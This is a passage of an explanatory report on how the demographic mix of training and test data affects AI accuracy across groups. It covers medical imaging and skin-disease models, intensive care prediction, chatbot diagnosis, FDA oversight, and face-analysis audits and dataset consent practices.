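The researchers also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter. They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any given region. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They compare cases with the same true answer, so that a difference in how common a disease is does not count as separation. If the distance is at most ε, and two models differ only in the last layer, then for either group

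change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Among X-rays that show fluid, if women's representations differ from men's by at most ε, they also differ by at most ε from those of all patients together. The last layer outputs "fluid" for representations in a certain region, so its accuracy on women must be within ε of its accuracy on all patients. This is true whether the model was fine-tuned on many women or none. Accuracy on women can therefore differ between two such models by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, accuracy on women can change by at most 4.5 points.

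The bound guarantees that the mix has little effect when separation is low, but the effect can also be small when separation is high. The bound is also hard to apply exactly. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only when the numbers are considered together. In the small skin collection, however, sampling noise made even random groups appear well separated. The measured value is therefore more useful for ranking traits than as a guarantee about any one group.

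Separation performed well as a ranking. It correlated with sensitivity in the X-ray, skin and comment data. The correlation persisted when the researchers fine-tuned every layer or trained models from scratch, although the proof does not directly apply to those cases.

They also added a penalty for separation during the initial training of the X-ray model. The penalty cut measured separation by about 13%, and the average change in group accuracy across allocations fell from 1 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. This is some evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, but a less accurate model may respond less to its data for other reasons.

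### Deciding which groups to balance

Before paying for new data, a builder can measure how far apart groups are in an existing model's representations. Alloula and colleagues did this for two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, the representations differed more by X-ray view and imaging procedure than by age, ethnicity or sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing it by sex or race improved accuracy little.

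These experiments divided the data into only two groups at a time and used only yes-or-no tasks. Most of them started from a model already trained on data from both groups, so even when a group's share of the fine-tuning data was 0%, the model had been trained on examples from that group earlier. The categories were also broad. A model whose accuracy is unaffected by the mix of white and non-white patients may still be affected by the share of a particular ethnic group within "non-white".

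Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the findings to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups. The skin experiments, for example, compared sexes, ages, image sources and places on the body, but not skin tones, so they don't show that a company short of images of dark skin can do without them. The findings also concern only training data. Someone would still have to test a system on members of a group to find out whether the group needs training data of its own.

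*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that accuracy on chest X-rays followed the make-up of the training sets and was lower for under-represented younger and older patients, which seems to contradict these results. But the study did not vary the age groups' shares. Older patients' X-rays may be harder to read, in which case accuracy would be lower for them at any share. The study also found better results for men in every dataset, including two with a more even balance of the sexes, although the gap was smaller in those two. Alloula and colleagues did vary the shares, so their results are stronger evidence of the shares' effect, at least for the one condition they studied.

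### How close to balance a dataset has to be

Pan and colleagues found that unbalanced mixes of training data can work as well as an exactly balanced one. They used four datasets, of birds, cars, faces and online comments, and divided each into four groups, one for each combination of the correct answer and a second feature, such as water birds on land. In their mathematical model, exact balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the four groups, and the best tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. They then trained models on 343 mixes of each dataset. In every dataset, several clearly unbalanced mixes did at least as well as exact balance.

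However, none of the 343 mixes left a group out, and the smallest possible share was about 1.6%. The result is consistent with the flat middle range that Rolf and colleagues found, but it gives no reason to think that a group can safely be left out.

Pan and colleagues also calculated which group's data a builder should add next, given the current mix. Adding data in this order improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. They demonstrated this on three starting mixes, which they chose because their theory predicted a large advantage, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

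Balancing the training data can also leave the gap between groups largely unchanged. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares models whose initial training used either the natural mix of patients or a race-balanced one. The difference between racial groups in the false positive rate changed significantly in only 15 of 78 comparisons, growing in seven and shrinking in eight. Switching to a different training method changed this difference more often, in 19 to 30 of every 52 comparisons.

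Alloula, Jones and colleagues found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) that correcting for some groupings gave worse results than no correction, and that the best way to narrow the gap between one set of groups was sometimes to correct for a different set. If an audit finds a gap between men and women, rebalancing the data by sex may therefore not be the right fix, because the cause might be a scanner or a hospital department that men and women use at different rates.

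### When extra data makes a model worse

The comparisons so far have mostly kept the total amount of training data fixed. In practice, people often get more data on a group by adding a whole new source, which changes more than the group's share.

Rolf and colleagues found that removing one study's skin images from the training data improved a model's performance on images from the other studies. The study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of them were benign, and many showed coloured patches that made them easy to recognise. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one. On images from the other studies, AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.905 when the SONIC images were removed, even though this left 44% less training data.

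In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals. They started with 1,500 patients from one hospital, added patients from others, and tested the models on patients from the first. Adding data from the hospital numbered 443 raised the score by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

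Adding records from other sites reduces random error by making the training set larger, but it also fits the model partly to patients and practices that differ from those where it will be used. At hospital 199, training on local data alone gave a score of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

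Shen and colleagues measured how similar two hospitals' data were by training a second model to tell which hospital a record came from. The easier this was, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the hospitals' mix of age, race and sex did not correlate significantly with the loss of performance. Two hospitals can serve similar populations and still differ in whom they admit to intensive care, or in what they record.

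The effect on the worst-served group was even less predictable. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the second result. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and the prediction for one patient would change the group's accuracy by 14 points.

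Adding training data can make a model perform worse for some groups, even when the data comes from the place where the model will be used. *When More is Less* (2023) added a second hospital's data to the first's and tested the models on the second hospital. Performance on the worst-served group fell in 43% of cases, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations. For example, if 30% of one hospital's X-rays show a disease and 5% of the other's do, a model trained on both can reduce its error by recognising the hospital from the look of the image. It will then miss sick patients at the hospital with few cases.

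Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the intensive care records again to test the usual rules for choosing a data source. They started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added up to 1,000 from another. Neither raising a racial group's share of the training set nor adding more patients from that group had a significant relationship with accuracy for that group. At hospital 458, every added source improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients recorded as "other".

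Even the similarity measure failed to predict changes in a group's accuracy. A better predictor was the difference between the predicted and true rates of an outcome in the group. Data sources that narrowed this difference tended to raise the group's accuracy. This finding is partly arithmetic, because the difference sets a minimum error rate. If a model predicts death for 10% of a group's patients and only 4% die, it must be wrong about at least 6% of them. Using the difference to choose a data source also requires outcome data for patients in the group.

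The choice of source made a large difference. For Black patients, the best available source raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the median source by 0.6, while the worst lowered it by 4.1. For white patients, the changes were 2.3, 0.7 and −3.4 points. Tan and colleagues also calibrated the models, adjusting their scores after training to match observed outcome rates. In the worst case, calibration turned a loss of 3.4 points for white patients into a gain of 1.2, but it deepened the loss for Black patients from 4.1 to 5.9 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that builders should choose the source well first and calibrate afterwards. To choose well, a hospital would have to test each source on its own patients from each group, and one with 42 Black patients on record has too few to do that reliably.

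## Skin disease: too few images of dark skin

The skin-image experiments described above do not settle whether a model needs images of dark skin to work well on dark skin. The same disease can look different on light and dark skin. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* that the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. Eczema looks red on lighter skin and purple on darker skin. A model that has learned to look for redness could miss both conditions on darker skin.

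### How developers train skin classifiers

Developers start with photographs labelled with a diagnosis, either the name of a disease or just "benign" or "malignant". They often use these to fine-tune a network already trained on everyday pictures. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model called DeepDerm on much the same data as a well-known classifier from 2017. They combined a public archive of skin-cancer images with two Stanford collections, a library from Edinburgh and pictures from the web. They randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing.

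Most large public image collections come from clinics and focus on skin cancer, which is less common in people with dark skin. Clinics also see fewer people with poor access to dermatologists. Most skin datasets do not record race or ethnicity, so developers may not notice which groups are missing. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) mentions one system whose validation data included only one person with the darkest skin type.

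### Measuring skin tone

Dermatologists usually describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns, always tans). The scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it matches instrument measurements of colour poorly. People also misjudge how easily they burn, and a dermatologist who has only a photograph has to guess the type.

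The Monk scale has ten shades and describes skin colour directly. Its designer meant people to hold cards showing the shades against the skin, but researchers often apply the scale to photographs, where lighting changes the result. When Google had annotators in the United States and India rate the same photographs, the two groups' skin tone ratings had different distributions.

Errors in these labels can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and the test set has equal numbers of each. If annotators put a random 20% of each group's images in the other group, the measured accuracies will be 78% and 72%, and the ten-point gap will look like six points.

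Skin tone may also affect how well models perform partly through the colour contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) found that models trained on a standard cancer archive did better when this contrast was higher.

### The Diverse Dermatology Images test

Until 2022, no public test set included biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues built one, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), from Stanford's clinic records. They searched for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had a biopsy between 2010 and 2020. They tried to match each lesion on skin of type V or VI with a lesion of the same diagnosis on skin of type I or II, from a patient of the same sex and a similar age who was photographed in the same three-year period. Where they found no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis.

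The result was 208 images of light skin (49 of cancers), 207 of dark skin (48 of cancers) and an unmatched group of 241 images of skin in between. Because the light and dark groups have nearly the same mix of cases, a difference in scores between them is unlikely to come from one group having harder diagnoses.

They tested DeepDerm, ModelDerm and a model trained on the HAM10000 collection. The table gives each model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

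| Model | Original test | All DDI | DDI light skin | DDI dark skin | Light, after fine-tuning | Dark, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. At the threshold chosen on its original test data, it detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. The HAM10000 model classified most lesions as benign on every skin tone, because a threshold that worked for its original images did not work for these images.

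Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two models whose weights they had. This closed the gap and also improved accuracy on light skin. They had also tried training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer without new images, but these did not reduce the gap. Together, these results are good evidence that the missing images were the problem. However, the fine-tuning and test images came from the same clinics, so the models might do worse elsewhere.

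### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease

All three models also did much worse on DDI's images of light skin than on their original tests. DeepDerm's score fell by 0.27 on light skin and by only a further 0.11 on dark skin. DDI includes uncommon diseases that the training sets mostly lacked, and benign lesions that looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, every model improved and ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the other two still did worse on dark skin.

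Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They took a model trained on cancer images and tested it on everyday conditions such as rashes and infections. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21; random guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14. On DDI, where the mix of diseases is similar across skin tones, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.14. For three other models the difference was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst group was not always the darkest.

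This is weaker evidence about skin tone than it appears. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it can't be negative, and with only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone produces one. The researchers also did not measure how much worse the AI performs when unfamiliar diseases appear on dark skin.

The result on disease is more convincing. It fits *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), in which a model matched dermatologists on new data after developers adjusted it to the expected mix of conditions. A clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin and rashes needs a model trained on images of those rashes on dark skin, because more photographs of melanoma on dark skin will not teach a model to recognise eczema.

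### When the labels are worse for one group

New images also need correct labels. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the DDI photographs without seeing the biopsy results, and took the majority view. The dermatologists identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. Daneshjou and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, though the first looks too small for that with fewer than 50 cancers in each group.

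Many developers get their training labels this way. If dermatologists with the same error rate labelled 100 new photographs of cancers on dark skin, they would label about 41 of them "benign". A model trained on those labels would learn the mistakes, as with the job-candidate ratings described earlier. The models fine-tuned on biopsy labels did better than the dermatologists on dark skin.

Doctors rarely biopsy a rash, however, so for most skin disease the label is an opinion, and these opinions often differ. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared dermatologists' diagnoses of the same 78 cases, which were harder than average. One dermatologist's first choice matched the consensus of two colleagues only 29% of the time.

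Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower for darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and about the same in two. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin, so it is unclear whether the diseases are harder to see on dark skin or the doctors had too little practice with it.

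### What doctors do with a fair model

In practice a doctor usually makes the diagnosis, so the important measure is the doctor's accuracy with the model's help. Groh and colleagues tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs of inflammatory-looking skin diseases, spread almost evenly across skin types, and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw a model's suggestion, which they could add to their list, make their first choice or ignore.

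Without help, the dermatologists listed the right disease 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, although the difference was not statistically significant for the dermatologists alone. The gap was seven points for primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients.

The model was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin types. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But they also widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by about five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among the dermatologists.

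An invented example shows how a model that is equally accurate for light and dark skin can widen the gap in doctors' accuracy. Suppose a doctor alone is right on 20% of light-skin cases and 16% of dark-skin cases, and the model is right on half of the cases the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor accepts half of the model's correct suggestions for light skin, accuracy rises to 20% + (80% × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40%. If the doctor accepts only 30% of them for dark skin, accuracy rises to 16% + (84% × 0.5 × 0.3) = 28.6%. The gap grows from 4 to 11.4 percentage points.

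Groh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. A model's average accuracy does not show whether it is right on the cases where the doctor needs help. It could be equally accurate for two groups and still correct fewer of the doctor's mistakes in one.

Moving the "update my top prediction" button from the top of the list to the bottom also made the dermatologists' first choices 12 points less accurate. The experiment used single photographs without a medical history, so accuracy would be different in a clinic. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a system will narrow a gap has to test it with the doctors who will use it.

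### Collecting images through search advertisements

Clinics see people only after they have sought care. To reach them earlier, researchers at Google and Stanford placed advertisements beside about 3,000 search terms, such as "rash pictures", for adults in the United States who were searching on a phone. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting image collection, the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN).

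After clicking, people read an explanation and completed an online consent process that an ethics board had approved. It told them that their photographs would become part of an open dataset and that somebody might still identify them. They uploaded one to three photographs and could answer questions about their age, sex, race and symptoms. Trained staff then covered faces, tattoos and other identifying details.

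About 657,000 people saw an advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 submitted photographs. After removing spam, duplicates and unsafe images, the researchers released 5,033 contributions. An advertiser charged per click would pay for about 18 clicks per usable contribution, plus the cost of removing identifying details and labeling the images.

Labelling takes scarce specialist time. Three dermatologists reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with health and demographic details, and one reviewed each of the rest. Dermatologists could offer a diagnosis 93% of the time when a photograph had full background information and three reviewers, but 59% of the time when it had no background information and one reviewer. Ward and colleagues warn that these labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis.

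SCIN includes many of the common rashes and infections that cancer archives lack, but it also has gaps. Of those who gave their details, two-thirds were women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian people were under-represented compared with the census. Fewer than 1.5% of contributors had skin in the three darkest Monk shades, which is at most about 75 people. With hundreds of possible conditions, that is far too few to measure accuracy for any one disease. People with rare or long-standing conditions are also scarce, partly because those who already have a diagnosis search for different things.

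Ward and colleagues conclude that covering the whole Monk scale would require collecting images more globally or deliberately recruiting people with darker skin. Newer collections take the first approach. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites PASSION, from sub-Saharan Africa, and DermaCon-IN, from India.

### Skin models and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

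The gap persists in newer evaluations. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review that pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for Fitzpatrick types I to III than for IV to VI, and that it fell in community clinics and on smartphone photographs. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) tested SkinGPT-4, a model that combines images and text, on common conditions in SCIN. Its scores differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin.

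Some developers now publish how well their systems perform for the worst-served group. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1's accuracy for the worst-served skin type was 41.4% on the Fitzpatrick17k collection. However, Daneshjou and colleagues consider that collection's labels unreliable.

Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 and asked each for three possible diagnoses. Gemini was more accurate overall but did worse on cancers in dark skin than in light or intermediate skin. Gemini also listed a cancer among its three diagnoses for about 77% of the benign lesions, and ChatGPT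 did so for about 58%. Chatbots that do this could send many healthy people to a dermatologist.

Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the researchers described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, ChatGPT left the confirmed cancer off its list more often, though this finding was exploratory and only just significant. A developer therefore can't make up for a lack of training images by adding a skin-type label to the prompt, and a wrong label may do harm.

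Smaller tests of these systems provide little evidence about the effect of skin tone. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, ChatGPT and three phone apps were right on 25% of images of light skin and 18% of images of dark skin. But each group had only 34 images, and testing four systems on the same images does not make the sample larger. Dolphin and Knowles found that, on the strictest measures, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash agreed with dermatologists about as often as another dermatologist did. But only about 18 of their 78 cases came from people who reported type V or VI skin, too few for a reliable comparison across skin types.

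### What the US regulator asks for

In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses scattered light to assess suspicious skin lesions. It helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the FDA required the manufacturer to test the device further after launch, in patients demographically representative of the US population.

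There was little evidence at the time for darker skin. In a study of 1,005 patients, DermaSensor counted 276 with Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, who had 48 skin cancers. OncoTherapy Network's *FDA clears non invasive AI device for skin cancer detection* gives the device's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, as 96% for types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI. For types IV to VI, that is about 44 of the 48 cancers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 80% to 98%.

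According to Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), the device's labelling states that there are fewer data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that doctors should decide whether to refer these patients primarily on clinical concern. This is honest, but it leaves the decision to non-specialists. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, AI help widened the gap in non-specialists' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. Testing the device's sensitivity in more patients will not show whether it has the same effect unless the study also records the doctors' decisions.

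The FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft from January 2025 and is marked "Not for Implementation". Its recommendations would not be binding even in final form, unlike the European Union's legal requirement for representative data. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

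These rules cover only software that counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices and finds that none appears to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

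## Face analysis: balanced test sets and what they cost to build

Four years before DDI, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a new test set in *Gender Shades* to expose a similar failure in commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of their face. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, changing only whose faces were in the test. They could not see the training data and did not alter the software.

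### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks. The US government had released IJB-A in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III), and 22 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for classifying sex and age, 86.2% of people had lighter skin.

For their test set, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high proportion of women, in countries where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. The photographs were on government websites under permissive licences. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type, and annotators determined sex from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3%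 of the set.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Results by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the test set. IBM's was 12.1%, but it would have been about 5.1% on a test set with IJB-A's mix if the error rate within each of the four groups had stayed the same.

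The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistently good in quality and included people with light and dark skin. Among these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, although only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women.

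Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine what caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose their training data. They suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in those data. They also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, since the parliamentary portraits in their test set were well lit and showed people facing the camera.

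### After the audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table again shows the percentage of faces misclassified.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
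| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Narrowing the gap also lowered their average error. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for about half of IBM's overall improvement and more than 70% of the improvement at Microsoft and Face++.

The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity made a difference, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have improved since. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random.

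IBM and Microsoft attributed much of their improvement in the second audit to better training data, but they did not publish what they had added and may also have changed their algorithms. The fine-tuning experiment on DDI is better evidence that targeted data collection can close a gap, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

IBM's choice of success metric made its progress look larger than it was. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 17.0%. IBM counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the hardest cases. The auditors counted every face the software classified, but this still left out faces it failed to detect.

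### A million faces from Flickr

IBM researchers also tried to give the field more varied data. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared eight face collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up more than 80% of the faces in six of them. They then annotated about 970,000 faces from YFCC-100M, a collection of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr.

Merler and colleagues argued that age, sex and skin colour do not capture all the ways faces differ. Their annotations therefore also covered the distances between facial features, facial symmetry and contrast, pose, and image resolution. They wanted to help researchers find out which kinds of face a collection lacked. But these measurements also describe the facial geometry of individual people, most of whom did not know that IBM had their pictures.

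Merler and colleagues chose YFCC-100M partly because many of its photographs had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The photographer normally grants this licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) pointed out that the people shown had not consented and that many of the photographers had never imagined this use. IBM replied that the project was research to make face recognition more accurate.

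ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent* quotes IBM's assurance that it gave access only to verified researchers and that individuals could opt out. But according to an NBC News report that Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses* quotes, photographers had to email IBM with links to the pictures they wanted removed, and removal was "almost impossible". People who don't know they are in a dataset also can't use an opt-out.

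The dataset led to years of litigation under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Plaintiffs sued IBM and companies they said had used its dataset. The case against IBM ended by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Amazon and Microsoft won their cases in October 2022. A court dismissed the case against Google in March 2024 because most of the alleged conduct had taken place outside Illinois, but it later allowed parts of an amended complaint to proceed. Google then settled on undisclosed terms, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*.

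### Gift cards for face scans

Asking people directly does not guarantee meaningful consent either. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google were offering people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), Google wanted the scans to train the face recognition in its Pixel phones. Google allegedly set daily quotas, told the contractors to prioritize people with dark skin, and encouraged them to approach homeless people.

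The contractors worked for the recruitment firm Randstad. Some of them said they had described the scan as a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign consent forms without reading them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). One former contractor said the instructions were to choose homeless people because they were the least likely to talk to the media. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) reports that many participants later said they had not known the phone was recording their faces.

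The City of Atlanta demanded an explanation. Google stopped the research, investigated, and said it had found violations by the contractor, according to the television station WTSP.

Google had identified a real gap in its data, and a phone that fails to recognise its owner is faulty. But a quota for a scarce group pressures recruiters to find people who will not refuse, so a company that sets one has to check how its contractors fill it.

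### Whether inclusion means more surveillance

Some critics object to the aim as well as the methods. Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, said that nobody should try to make such an invasive system more accurate. Cyril, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*, argued that the US criminal legal system is already biased, so better face recognition would make it easier to use the technology against people of colour. On this view, people who contribute face data to a more diverse dataset may be helping to build a tool for watching their own community.

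A group can be scarce in benchmarks and still be a frequent target of face recognition. When Buolamwini and Gebru wrote, at least 117 million Americans were in police face recognition networks, and an investigation of 100 police departments had found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face searches. Leaving African Americans out of a test set would have kept them in those networks while hiding how often the software confused them with somebody else, an error that can lead to a false accusation. Buolamwini and Gebru want outsiders to monitor both how accurate these systems are and how people use them.

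The reply is more convincing for test data than for training data. Test results can give a city grounds to reject a system, whereas training data make the system more capable whatever its purpose. The purpose also matters, since a phone's owner benefits from being recognised and a person under surveillance usually does not. Better accuracy did not settle the question for the audited companies. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon announced that they would suspend sales to police.

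### Paying people for their photographs

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a test set whose subjects agreed to take part and were paid. Sony AI published the set in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas.

Sony AI hired companies that recruit people online. Each participant signed a consent form that explained the risks, including misuse of the pictures to make deepfakes. The recruiters could not pay participants to recruit others, because friends or relatives might feel pressured to join. The project used a generative model to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff then checked every image.

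Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI then has 30 days to remove their photographs. It tries to replace them with similar ones and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) notes that withdrawal cannot undo software or publications that others have already derived from the data.

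The people in the photographs earned at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times that wage. Sony AI paid the recruiters about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. These figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years.

The researchers excluded most of the photographs from the dataset. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications, 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the submitter might not have been the person shown. The recruiters' fees therefore come to about $30 per published photograph. At that price, a collection as large as Diversity in Faces would cost about $29 million before any checking or legal work.

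The effort to broaden the data may have encouraged fraud. Recruiters offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which made it more profitable to submit a stranger's picture from the internet. The photographs that the researchers removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so the checks also changed the balance of the dataset. When the researchers searched more closely for a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants, they found pictures of 14 online. If that rate of 3.5% holds for the other participants, the dataset may include more than 50 other people whose pictures came from somebody else.

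### Traits, cameras and conditions

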